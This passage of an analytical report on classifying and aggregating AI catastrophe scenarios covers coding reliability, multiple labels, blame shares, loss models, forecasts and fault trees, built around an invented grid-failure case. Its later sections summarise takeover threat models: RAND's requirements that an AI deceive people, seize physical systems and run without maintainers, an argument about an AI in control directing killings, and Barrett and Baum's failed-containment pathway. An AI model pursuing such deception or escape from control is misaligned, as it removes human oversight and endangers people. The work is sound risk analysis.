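| (b) | Rival state wrongly blamed | Clinics and water treatment stop |
| (c) | Blackout | Blackout |
| (d) | Failure at every operator | Failure at every operator |

Both chains start from the failure of the AI system, which none of the rules based on harm would show. This is partly luck, because the form has only four lines. If there were a fifth, the coder would have to enter both the shared AI system and the heatwave on it, and whichever the coder wrote first would become the starting point.

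### How often coders agree

Detailed rules don't guarantee that two people will reach the same answer. Winkler, Ott and Becher (2009), in *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany*, compared how two official coding offices classified 372 death certificates under the previous edition of the classification. The offices chose the same three-digit code for 209 certificates (56%) and the same broad chapter for 78.2%. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69 for chapters, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

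In a study of cardiovascular deaths, Antini, Rajs and colleagues compared how a Chilean coder and one in the United States coded death certificates of people aged 60 or over. The two agreed on 76.4% of all the causes recorded. Agreement was higher in a project in rural India that used verbal autopsy, in which staff interview relatives about each death. Two trained physicians independently chose a cause from each interview. *How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost* reports that they picked the same chapter for 1,255 of 1,329 deaths, or 94%, with a kappa of 0.93.

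The Indian figure is for broad chapters, and it comes from physicians who had the same training and worked on one project. The German comparison, between two offices that routinely code deaths, is probably closer to what happens when separate institutions apply a shared list. AI scenarios are likely to be even harder to classify consistently because they are imagined, whereas a death certificate describes something that has happened and is coded under rules revised over decades. Agreement on detailed headings for AI scenarios probably won't exceed 56%.

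### Several labels per accident

Aviation safety officials have solved the same problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government officials and industry leaders, maintain a joint list of 36 categories for accidents and incidents. Under ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), an investigator can assign more than one category to the same event. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, the accident goes under both engine failure and loss of control.

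To prevent accidents, ICAO wants investigators to record and analyse every pertinent element. Somebody who studies engine failures needs that accident in the sample, and so does somebody who trains pilots to recover control. A rule that allowed only one category would leave the accident out of one of their samples.

Severity doesn't affect the category. ICAO notes that accidents and incidents generally differ only in how badly they injure people or damage the aircraft, so a near miss can have the same label as a crash. In the grid case, a harmless failure of the dispatch system that engineers fixed within an hour would go under the same heading as the failure that ended in war. An engineer would want this, because the harmless failure reveals the same fault. Under a largest-loss rule, the two events would be filed far apart, and the harmless one might not be listed at all.

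ICAO allows multiple labels in some cases and restricts them in others. If a broken part forces a plane to land with its wheels up, investigators record both the broken part and the abnormal landing. But if a component failure cuts a drone's data link and the drone strays from its path, they record only the component failure, not loss of control. When turbulence injures a passenger in the cabin, they record the injury as turbulence, not as a cabin safety event. ICAO sets these rules for one pair of categories at a time, and no general principle seems to connect them.

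The labels also don't show which event came first. An engine failure that leads to a loss of control gets the same two labels as a loss of control that damages an engine. An investigator can check the full accident report to find this out, but an imagined scenario has no such report, so its writer has to record the order.

### Why shares of blame don't add up

Giving a scenario several labels avoids having to choose a main cause, but people still ask how much of the harm was due to AI. Suppose the AI fault and the heatwave were both necessary for the blackout in the grid case. Without the fault, all 352,000 people who died would have lived, so the fault accounts for 100% of the deaths. The same is true of the heatwave, so the two shares add up to 200%.

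There is no mistake in the arithmetic. Each share is the answer to a question about removing one cause and leaving the other in place, and there may be more than one way to prevent the same death. Adding later causes raises the total further:

| Cause removed | Deaths prevented | Share of the 352,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fault | 352,000 | 100% |
| Heatwave | 352,000 | 100% |
| False accusation | 300,000 | 85% |
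| Failure of clinics and water treatment | 50,000 | 14% |
| Sum | 1,054,000 | 299% |

Epidemiologists meet the same problem with the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. In an invented example, lung cancer kills 50 in every 1,000 workers who smoke and breathe asbestos, 10 in 1,000 who only smoke, 5 in 1,000 who only breathe asbestos and 1 in 1,000 who do neither. Among workers with both exposures, 5 of the 50 deaths would still have occurred without smoking, so smoking's attributable fraction is 45/50, or 90%. Without asbestos, 10 would still have occurred, so asbestos's fraction is 40/50, or 80%. The two fractions add up to 170%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 49 of the 50 deaths, or 98%.

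Phenylketonuria is a real case in which both fractions are close to 100%. Children with this inherited disease suffer brain damage if they eat an ordinary diet, but a special diet from birth largely prevents it. The damage can therefore be attributed almost entirely to genes and also almost entirely to diet. By contrast, when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, removing one prevents nothing, so each gets a share of zero. If two companies' models could each guide a group through making a chemical weapon, a strict but-for test would therefore clear both companies.

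The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it, forces the total to 100%. It gives equal shares to causes that are all necessary, so the AI fault and the heatwave would each account for 176,000 deaths. But an analyst might reasonably list reliance on a single product and careless testing as separate causes, since removing either would have prevented the nationwide failure. The two causes that involve AI would then account for two-thirds of the deaths, or about 235,000, although the facts of the case are the same. The software company would benefit from a longer list of causes unrelated to software.

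Any division therefore depends on which causes people choose to count and how finely they split them. People usually count the ones that somebody should have handled differently, which is why few would blame the heatwave. A court can reasonably judge on that basis, but a report that AI caused "half" of the deaths in a scenario would present such a judgement as a measurement. It is safer to record which harms, if any, would not have happened without the AI fault.

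### Chin's seven dimensions

An analyst can describe a scenario by several features instead of choosing one heading for it or dividing the blame among its causes. Chin does this for six risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. The table gives Chin's seven dimensions and his coding of CBRN risk. The last column applies the same dimensions to a contagious disease that someone makes with the help of AI and deliberately releases.

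| Dimension | Question | CBRN in Chin's coding | Contagious epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Intentional |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something unwanted or fail at something wanted? | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Did the risk come from humans, AI or both? | Humans | Humans |
| Polarity | Did one agent cause it, or several interacting? | Single-agent | Single-agent |
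| Linearity | Was the path direct, or did it involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Did the harm stay with those directly involved? | Internalized | Externalized |
| Order | Was the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | First-order | First-order, then second-order |

Coding an epidemic as linear is hard to defend because infection is a feedback loop, in which each patient can infect more people. If each patient infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. If each infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out after an average of about ten cases in total. A modest change in how easily the disease spreads can greatly change the harm, which is typical of non-linear systems.

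Chin's historical precedent, the 2001 anthrax attack, partly explains the choice. The attack killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the harm depended mainly on how many people came into contact with the contaminated letters. But Chin's description of the biological pathway also includes measures to make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Events after a pathogen's release are not linear, even though the route from a design tool to the release may well be.

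"Internalized" fits even less well. Chin uses the term for harm that falls mostly on people or organisations directly involved in the activity. Even if an attacker's intended targets count as involved, an epidemic soon spreads to people on other continents whom nobody targeted. "First-order" fits better, because illness is the direct effect of releasing a pathogen, and Chin allows a first-order risk to be non-linear. Closed borders and overwhelmed hospitals would be second-order effects.

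These codes matter because Chin attaches measures to them. He recommends traditional risk management for linear risks, and methods such as system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the controls on a complex system can fail, for non-linear ones. His measures for externalized risks include algorithmic impact assessments and systems thinking. Someone who planned for an epidemic using only the CBRN codes would miss the measures designed for harm that spreads.

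A more basic limitation is that Chin chose the six headings before applying the dimensions. Three came from the capability tests that leading developers already run. Chin considered the other three because people increasingly take them seriously, and picked them partly because their dimensions differed, so the dimensions had some influence on the list but did not generate it. The seven questions allow 192 combinations of answers, excluding the code "variable", which Chin uses where a dimension isn't specifically relevant. None of the six headings has "incompetent" as its competency, although a system that fails at its job causes the blackout in the grid case. Starting from the dimensions would have exposed that gap.

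The dimensions can't replace the headings either. CBRN and cyber offence have the same code on six of the seven dimensions and differ only in entity, which is "humans" for one and "variable" for the other. The codes don't show that one involves pathogens and the other computers. The paper's coding also isn't fully consistent. In the discussion of gradual loss of control, competency and order are both "variable", but in the summary table they are "competent" and "first-order". This is probably a slip and affects only two of 42 codes, but it happened with one person coding six risks.

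Chin's other tool, the pathway model, is more useful for the grid case. For each risk he names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario and considers where measures could interrupt it. The format fits poorly when there is no clear event. Environmental harm builds up continuously, and for geopolitical risk Chin writes that the event "could be triggered by any event". The pathways also overlap. International conflict is a possible consequence of a cyberattack and the consequence under geopolitical risk. Chin acknowledges that real risks are far more interconnected than his separate analyses suggest, and he doesn't estimate their probability or severity.

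In the grid case, the dimensions would work best if applied to each step separately. The dispatch failure was unintentional and resulted from an incompetent system. The war was an intentional human decision and a second-order effect. Each step is fairly clear to code, but a single code for the whole scenario would have to be "variable" on most of the dimensions.

### Systems, spread and prevention

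*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a scenario into three parts: the breakdown of a critical system, which is any system or process whose disruption could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form; a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world; and a failure to prevent or limit the other two. In an asteroid impact, for example, the failure is that nobody could deflect the asteroid, the spread mechanism is dust in the atmosphere, and the critical system is food production, which collapses without sunlight.

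This is a form of multiple labelling, since one scenario can affect several systems and spread in several ways. It groups scenarios that an outcome list would separate. Asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so growing food without sunlight would help with all of them. A reader could easily miss this on a list that put nuclear war under "war" and eruptions under "natural disasters". Avin and colleagues add that a measure isn't automatically a priority because it helps against several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

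The scheme handles epidemics better than Chin's CBRN codes do because it separates spread from the initial release. This makes it hard to overlook that a modern pandemic becomes global through the combination of a self-replicating pathogen and transport hubs such as airports.

Avin and colleagues put eight scenarios into a table of critical systems and spread mechanisms, but they left out failures of prevention. Including them would have split every scenario into many. A pandemic that began because a government underfunded the monitoring of animal diseases would need a separate entry from one that began with an accidental laboratory release, and each could be divided again by who failed to do what. They are right that a table with these failures would be difficult to produce. But the failures are probably the most important part for an AI developer, because they show what somebody could have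 done differently.

The grid case is national, which is smaller than the scheme was designed for, but the same three questions still help. The critical systems are electricity, water and health care. The spread mechanism is less obvious. The fault spread unnoticed through purchasing, as each operator bought the same software long before the heatwave, rather than through a failure travelling from one operator to the next. Prevention failed at several points, so it is worth recording separately for each step.

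### A record for the grid case

A usable record can combine these methods. It needs one heading for counting, other headings for searching, and the causal steps for anyone who wants to prevent the harm. The front sheet for the grid case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Operators share a poorly tested AI dispatch system. It fails in a heatwave, and the blackout leads to a war and an epidemic. |
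| Status | Invented, with no estimate of likelihood |
| Where the tracing stops | The pressures on whoever chose the AI system |
| Main heading | Infrastructure failure |
| Filing rule | First harm on the pathway |
| Other headings | War; mass death from disease |
| Deaths by immediate cause | Blackout 2,000; war 300,000; epidemic 50,000 |
| AI's part | Malfunction, necessary for all 352,000 deaths |
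| Critical systems | Electricity, water, health care |
| Spread | The same software at every operator |

A second table has a row for each step. The two causes of the failure share a row because neither would have caused it alone. The entries for missing prevention are examples of what an analyst might write.

| Step | Mechanism | Missing prevention | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition → shared, poorly tested AI | Competitive pressure | Compulsory tests | Assumed |
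| Shared AI and heatwave → failure everywhere | Malfunction in untested conditions | A second product in use | Assumed |
| Failure everywhere → blackout | Supply and demand no longer match | Manual control | Strong |
| Blackout → rival state blamed | Human misjudgement | Proof before accusation | Weak |
| Rival state blamed → war | Deliberate attack | Talks between governments | Weak |
| Blackout → clinics and water treatment stop | Dependence on electricity | Tested backup power | Fairly strong for a long blackout |
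| Clinics and water treatment stop → epidemic | Natural infection | Emergency water and care | Depends on the infections present |

Choosing the main heading by first harm is a reasonable default because it gives a single answer here and doesn't depend on guesses about death tolls. A list for insurers might use the largest loss instead. Either way, the record should state the rule, so that someone with a different purpose can refile the case. The list also needs a tie-break for when two harms begin together. WHO relies on the order of writing, which suggests that even an arbitrary tie-break is good enough if everybody uses it.

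The division between a main heading and others also has a precedent at WHO. The tables that statisticians use for counting give each disease one place, but the database behind them can show it in several. WHO also advises anyone keeping electronic records to store the health worker's exact words alongside the code, so that people can check the coding later. For the same reason, a scenario's description should stay in its author's own words, even if a coder thinks it belongs under different terms.

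Keeping such records takes a lot of work. An outcome list needs one entry for the grid case, whereas this format needs ten on the front sheet and another 21 about the steps. More entries also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of those 21 entries, they would produce identical tables only about 11% of the time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has kept its scheme fairly simple for similar reasons. Its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* gives as a guiding principle that relatively simple coding greatly improves data quality, and it includes only categories that are common or important.

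Somebody also has to maintain the rules. Bird strikes were coded as "other" in the aviation list until they got their own category in 2008, and anyone who wanted a consistent history then had to recode the old ones. Medical emergencies among passengers moved from cabin safety to a new category in 2013. The *Coding Guide* (2010) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives coders in Europe a standard checklist with a section on data quality, which staff have to amend whenever the rules, categories or software change. ICAO also has a standing group that reviews how investigators classify accidents involving larger aeroplanes. It includes about 17 states, about 16 members from international organisations and manufacturers, and about 11 from ICAO itself.

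Few organisations that keep lists of AI scenarios could afford anything similar. They could instead complete the front sheet for every scenario and the table of steps only for those that somebody intends to act on. A second person could code a sample and compare the results. The Indian project assigned two physicians to every death in its first year, found that they nearly always agreed, and used one from then on. An organisation could also switch to one coder per scenario, but only after its coders had agreed as often as the physicians did.

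## Adding up probabilities and losses across categories

Once every scenario has a main heading, insurers and forecasters can estimate the probability or losses for each heading and add up the estimates. The total will be wrong if it counts the same deaths under two headings. Even a correct total doesn't show whether the disasters tend to happen together.

### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such numbers for AI. It assumes that nobody can put a probability on a harm that nobody has thought of. Past losses are a poor guide to a new technology, and people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen.

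Their remedy is to have one group describe imagined catastrophes in detail and another estimate the financial losses. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. It then asked insurers to estimate property damage, lost business and medical costs for workers in the area. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

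In each round, an agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes one scenario. Underwriters, who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency then combines their figures with estimates for disasters that have occurred and publishes the result. The underwriters should be separate from the scenario's writers because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. An underwriter who finds an end-of-the-world story far-fetched can give it a frequency close to zero.

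Each type of risk has its own loss process, a mathematical description of losses that arrive at random times and in random sizes. Two quantities do most of the work: the frequency λ (how many events to expect per year) and the average severity ξ (the average loss per event). The expected annual loss is λ × ξ. If a certain kind of accident happened three times in 30 years and killed 10, 20 and 60 people, its frequency is 0.1 a year and its average severity is 30 deaths, so the expected loss is 3 deaths a year. For an imagined catastrophe there is nothing to count, and the underwriters have to supply both numbers. The analyst then adds up the types:

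```
total expected loss = (λ₁ × ξ₁) + (λ₂ × ξ₂) + (λ₃ × ξ₃) + ...
```

Carpenter and colleagues use this to work out what somebody who doesn't speculate would miss. If that person has a probability π of noticing an imagined risk anyway, they underestimate its expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If the risk has an expected loss of 35 deaths a year and the person has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, they underestimate the loss by 28 deaths a year.

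This is weaker evidence for speculation than it looks, because the shortfall is measured against the speculators' own estimate. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' guesses about losses but assumes they average out to zero. If underwriters usually guess too high, someone who ignored the scenario could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do consider panicky underwriters whose figures lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. They find this more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

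They give four examples of categories:

- Critical infrastructure disruptions, such as interference with air, sea or ground transport.
- Energy system compromises, such as a coordinated failure of power grids.
- Biological risks, such as the design and release of a new pathogen.
- Military escalation, such as unauthorised control of advanced weapons.

According to a footnote, the groups of events must "ultimately be disjoint" before anyone can add their probabilities. Two events are disjoint if they can't both happen. On one throw of a die, the chance of a one or a six is 1/6 + 1/6. With two dice, the chance of at least one six is 11/36, not 12/36, because simple addition counts a double six twice.

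The four examples don't meet this condition as they stand. Electric trains stop when the grid fails, so a single attack could belong to both the first and second categories. In the grid case, the epidemic is natural, and the war doesn't match the example of military escalation because the armed forces never lost control of their weapons. An underwriter who followed the descriptions closely would therefore put the whole case under energy, while one who followed the short headings would put it under three categories.

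In the paper's list of limitations, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that risks in different families can be "correlated and cascading", as when damage to power grids and transport hurts financial markets. They also note that attacks may come in bursts after somebody finds a new method. They say that changes to the model could account for correlation, and that speculation would still improve estimates. They don't make the changes, so in the model as written, a blackout today has no effect on the chance of a war next week.

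Expected losses can be added across categories whether or not the risks are related, provided that each death is counted only once. The paper also adds the variances of the separate loss processes (variance is the standard measure of spread around the average), which is correct only if the losses are uncorrelated. If one disaster tends to bring on another, the true variance is higher than this sum, and an insurer who relied on the sum would hold too little money for a very bad year.

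Carpenter and colleagues define each scenario as a graph of events, much like the graph of the grid case, with the actor and action that lead from one event to the next. Their scenarios could therefore include the missing information. An agency could record the blackout, the war and the epidemic as one scenario with one frequency and a combined loss. The connection between the three events would be lost only if somebody later split the loss by category.

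### Counting the same deaths three times

Suppose the whole grid case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. It kills 352,000 people, so the expected loss is 35.2 deaths a year. A list could show this in at least three ways.

| Method | Infrastructure failure | War | Disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole case under its first harm | 35.2 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Whole case under every heading it fits | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 105.6 |
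| Deaths split by immediate cause | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 35.2 |

The second row's total is three times too high. This mistake is easy to make if different people write the scenarios. A power engineer might describe a blackout that ends in war and disease, a diplomat might describe the same war and trace it back to the blackout, and a doctor might trace the epidemic back in the same way. Each would be right to count everyone who died. An analyst who didn't realise that all three had described the same event would also add up the probabilities and get 3 in 10,000.

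The total in the third row is correct, and so is each figure as a count of deaths by immediate cause. But in this row the blackout accounts for only 0.2 deaths a year, 1/150 as many as the war. Anybody who used the row to rank dangers would put infrastructure failure last, although none of the 35.2 deaths would occur without the blackout.

Classifying the whole case by its first harm avoids that problem but puts a zero in the war column. A defence ministry reading that column would not learn that a software fault could start a war.

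An analyst can keep both kinds of information by using two columns, one for deaths by immediate cause and one for all deaths that follow from each harm. In the grid case, the first column would contain 0.2, 30 and 5, and the second would contain 35.2, 30 and 5. Only the first column should have a total. The second would add up to 70.2 because it would count the deaths from war and disease twice, once under their own categories and once as consequences of the blackout.

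Splitting the deaths creates another problem if somebody treats the three rows as separate risks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. If they were independent, all three disasters would occur in the same year about once in a trillion years. In the grid case they always occur together, so all three occur once in 10,000 years. A relief agency that prepared only for the worst row, the war, would plan for 300,000 deaths but face 352,000.

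### What a list of probabilities leaves out

The grid case is extreme because its three harms always occur together. More often, one cause makes several harms likely without making any of them certain.

Suppose a list gives each of three outcomes a 1% chance this year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%. Suppose instead that they can happen only through a common cause, which has a 2% chance of occurring and, if it occurs, has a 50% chance of triggering each outcome, independently of the others. Each outcome still has a 1% chance, so the list is unchanged.

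| Result | If independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None of the outcomes | 97.03% | 98.25% |
| Exactly one | 2.94% | 0.75% |
| Exactly two | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| At least one | 2.97% | 1.75% |

The average number of outcomes is 0.03 a year with or without the common cause. With it, bad years are rarer but much worse, and all three outcomes happen in the same year 2,500 times as often. An insurer with only enough money to pay for one disaster at a time would do well in most years but go bankrupt when several happened together.

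The difference also matters during a crisis. After the first outcome has occurred, each of the others still has a 1% chance if they are independent. With the common cause, the chance is 50%, because the first outcome shows that the cause has occurred. An emergency planner would then have more reason to keep some doctors in reserve instead of sending them all to the first disaster.

Nobody can work out the right column from the list alone. With three outcomes at 1% each, the chance of at least one could be as low as 1%, if they always occur together, or as high as 3%, if they never do. To describe the relationship completely, a forecaster would have to give a probability for every combination of outcomes. Three outcomes have eight combinations, counting the one in which none occurs, but ten outcomes have 1,024. Naming a few common causes and estimating the probability and effects of each is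 much less work. The example above needs only two extra numbers, 2% for the cause and 50% for each outcome once the cause has occurred.

### How forecasters divided the risks

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of how people forecast overlapping categories. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity, both from any cause and from particular causes, including nuclear weapons, AI and disease. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* dates the tournament from June to October 2022, so the forecasts predate most of today's AI systems and are best treated as a historical record.

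For catastrophes by 2100, the median superforecaster gave probabilities of 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for biological causes. Engineered pathogens had a separate median of 0.8%. An epidemic from a pathogen that AI helped to design could plausibly count under both AI and engineered pathogens, and a nuclear war that an AI started could count under both AI and nuclear weapons. A size threshold doesn't determine which category such deaths belong in, so two forecasters could agree on the probability of every event and still give different probabilities for AI.

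The separate causes add up to 7.93%, less than the 9% median for a catastrophe from any cause. If people had counted many deaths twice, we would expect the sum to exceed that median. The lower sum is mildly reassuring, but other things could have lowered it and hidden some double counting.

Medians don't add up the way averages do. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3% total risk, the first entirely from nuclear war, the second from AI and the third from disease. The median for each source is zero, because two of the three forecasters gave it zero, but the median for the total is 3%.

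The threshold can also lower the sum. If a nuclear war killed 6% of humanity and an epidemic that followed killed another 6%, the two together would count as a catastrophe, but neither would count on its own. Applying the threshold to each category separately can therefore miss disasters whose deaths are spread across several categories.

Some forecasts were conditional, which makes them more useful for finding common causes. In a separate survey, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised this to 1% on the assumption that AI about as capable as people at most tasks, or similarly transformative AI, arrives by 2070. If its arrival would also make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely, all three risks depend on it, and adding or multiplying them as separate risks would be a mistake.

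Conditional forecasts also allow a check for consistency. A person who believed both figures could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because 1% of 22.5% is already the whole 0.225%. The published figures are group medians, so individual forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, but an organiser could ask each of them about it.

In later work, the tournament's organisers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events that should change people's estimates of extinction risk. They turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each event would shift their estimate. This method is closer to tracing a causal pathway than to listing outcomes, though results from so few forecasters may not be reliable.

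Errors in the probability estimates are a bigger worry than double counting, and avoiding double counting would not make up for them. When members of the public estimated the risk of extinction, their median answer was 5% under one phrasing of the question and 1 in 15 million under another. In a world of eight billion people, those answers imply 400 million and about 530 expected deaths, respectively.

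### RAND's three routes to extinction

A team at RAND, an American research organisation, avoided probabilities in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted the value of such forecasts for policy. Instead, they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

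They looked at three routes to human extinction. They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and live too far apart for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to kill everyone. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. They judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, and the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

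Each of these findings is about one route, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that a capable attacker might realistically use several methods together. For example, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The researchers add that a collapsed society would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe. However, none of the conclusions that Vermeer summarises is about nuclear weapons and a pathogen together.

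Combining methods could bring humanity much closer to extinction than any one method would alone. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million. A second that killed 99% of the survivors would leave 800,000, and a third would leave 8,000, not far above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000.

The calculation assumes that each disaster is as deadly to the survivors as the last one was to everybody else, which may not be true. People who escaped a pandemic would mostly live in remote places, which missiles aimed at large cities would also miss. If every method spares the same few villages, combining them will not kill everyone. The pairing in the RAND study avoids this problem by aiming the weapons at the survivors. The attacker must therefore still be able to find targets and launch missiles after society has collapsed, and the RAND team identified operating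 without human help as one of the hard requirements.

The AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one was missing.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND's study should have started with loss of control. Once people have lost control to an AI system, it argues, the system could easily kill them in many ways. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. The system also wouldn't have to hurry, because the loss of control would probably last.

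The two sides are partly answering different questions. RAND tested whether particular weapons could kill everyone, while the Observatory assumed an AI system already in charge and asked what could stop it. If the Observatory is right, all three routes depend on the same loss of control, and a system that failed with one could try another. Listing a low probability for each route as if they were separate risks would then be badly misleading, even if each number was a fair estimate for that route alone. But the argument gives little evidence of how likely the loss of control is, or that a system in charge would want everyone dead, and most of the probability depends on those two questions.

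### Fault trees

A list of categories can't show that the disaster needs all four of RAND's requirements at once. Engineers represent such combinations with fault trees, which Critch and Russell adapted for their questions about accountability. A fault tree has a disaster at the top, called the top event, and branches down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

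The war in the grid case, for instance, sits above an OR gate, since governments could also go to war for reasons unrelated to electricity. One branch leads to an AND gate that joins the blackout, the false accusation and the decision to fight. The epidemic has a similar branch that includes the same blackout, so an analyst has to treat the blackout as one event that appears twice. Suppose the blackout has a 2% chance of happening, and that it leads to war half the time and, independently, to an epidemic half the time. If we ignore other routes, the chance of getting both is 0.5%. Multiplying the 1% for war by the 1% for the epidemic would give 0.01%, which is 50 times too low.

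Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. An artificial superintelligence is an AI system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves its own hardware or software until it is superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and then causes a catastrophe. Six conditions all have to hold:

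- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so that the system gains its decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The first three conditions explain how the system becomes powerful, and the last three explain why it does harm. Experts disagree about nearly all of them. For example, some researchers doubt that people could build a seed AI, and others think a sufficiently intelligent system would become cooperative by itself. A sceptic and a pessimist can use the same tree to find the condition they disagree about, which would be hard with a heading such as "human extinction".

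Barrett and Baum also connect the tree to an influence diagram, in which arrows show how a decision affects the events. One decision can affect several conditions, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, enhancing people's mental abilities might help them keep up with a superintelligence, but enhanced people might also build an unsafe one.

They assign no probabilities, because many of the values are highly uncertain and estimating them properly would take much more research. Someone with no strong opinion who filled in the numbers anyway might give each of the six conditions a 50% chance and multiply them, which gives 1.6%. Describing the same route in 12 steps, again at 50% each, would give 0.02%. The risk is the same in both cases, but people who don't know what to say about a step tend to choose a number near the middle, so splitting the route into more steps lowers the estimate.

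Multiplying also gives too low an answer if the conditions tend to hold together but the forecaster treats them as independent. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of meeting each of RAND's four requirements. If these were independent, its chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. But a system that could deceive people well enough to get their help could probably also gain control of the equipment it needed. If meeting one requirement raised the chance of meeting each further one to 80%, the chance of meeting all four would be about 5%, roughly 500 times as high. As with the arrows in the grid case, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. This is hard because it means taking seriously a world that may already seem absurd.

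A fault tree can't account for routes that aren't in it. Barrett and Baum say their model concentrates on recursive self-improvement. It doesn't cover a terrorist with a biology model, a slow loss of human influence or the grid case. Anyone who multiplied the probabilities of their six conditions and treated the product as the risk from AI would leave out most AI catastrophe scenarios. Ten independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance of causing a disaster, would together have a 14.9% chance of causing at least one.

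An analyst can add another branch under the top OR gate and label it "other routes". Its probability is a guess, but omitting the branch amounts to guessing zero. If the six conditions give 1.6% and the analyst assigns 5% to other routes, the total is about 6.5%. Most of that comes from the "other routes" branch, so further work on the six conditions would hardly change the total. Finding out what belongs in that branch would help more, and that requires writing new scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

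## Choosing safeguards from a list of outcomes

Once people have estimated the losses under each heading, they usually give the heading an owner, a test and a budget. In a government, the health ministry might be responsible for epidemics, the energy regulator for blackouts and the defence ministry for war. In the grid case, all three harms occur because operators in a hurry to cut costs bought a poorly tested AI system. Since responsibilities are assigned by outcome, nobody has the job of dealing with that hurry.

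### Who owns a shared cause

Meta uses its list of outcomes to decide most of its catastrophic-risk work on a new model, including which tests staff run and which safeguards the model needs before release. A harm that isn't on the list triggers none of this work, although Meta also has a general risk review for all its product launches.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible for all three domains, which avoids a common problem with dividing responsibility by heading. The officer must also ensure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. If poor security let thieves steal a model with both hacking and biological skills, the same two people would be responsible for both dangers. This is a sensible way to handle causes that several headings share, at least on paper and inside one company. But under the framework, nobody is responsible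 for the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, and the person who approves releases presumably feels that pressure too.

Other developers' published documents are less clear about who does what. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, put together a description of a generic AI developer from public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found four duties with no named owner:

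- Keeping the policy on access up to date.
- Assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries.
- Pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system.
- Reporting incidents.

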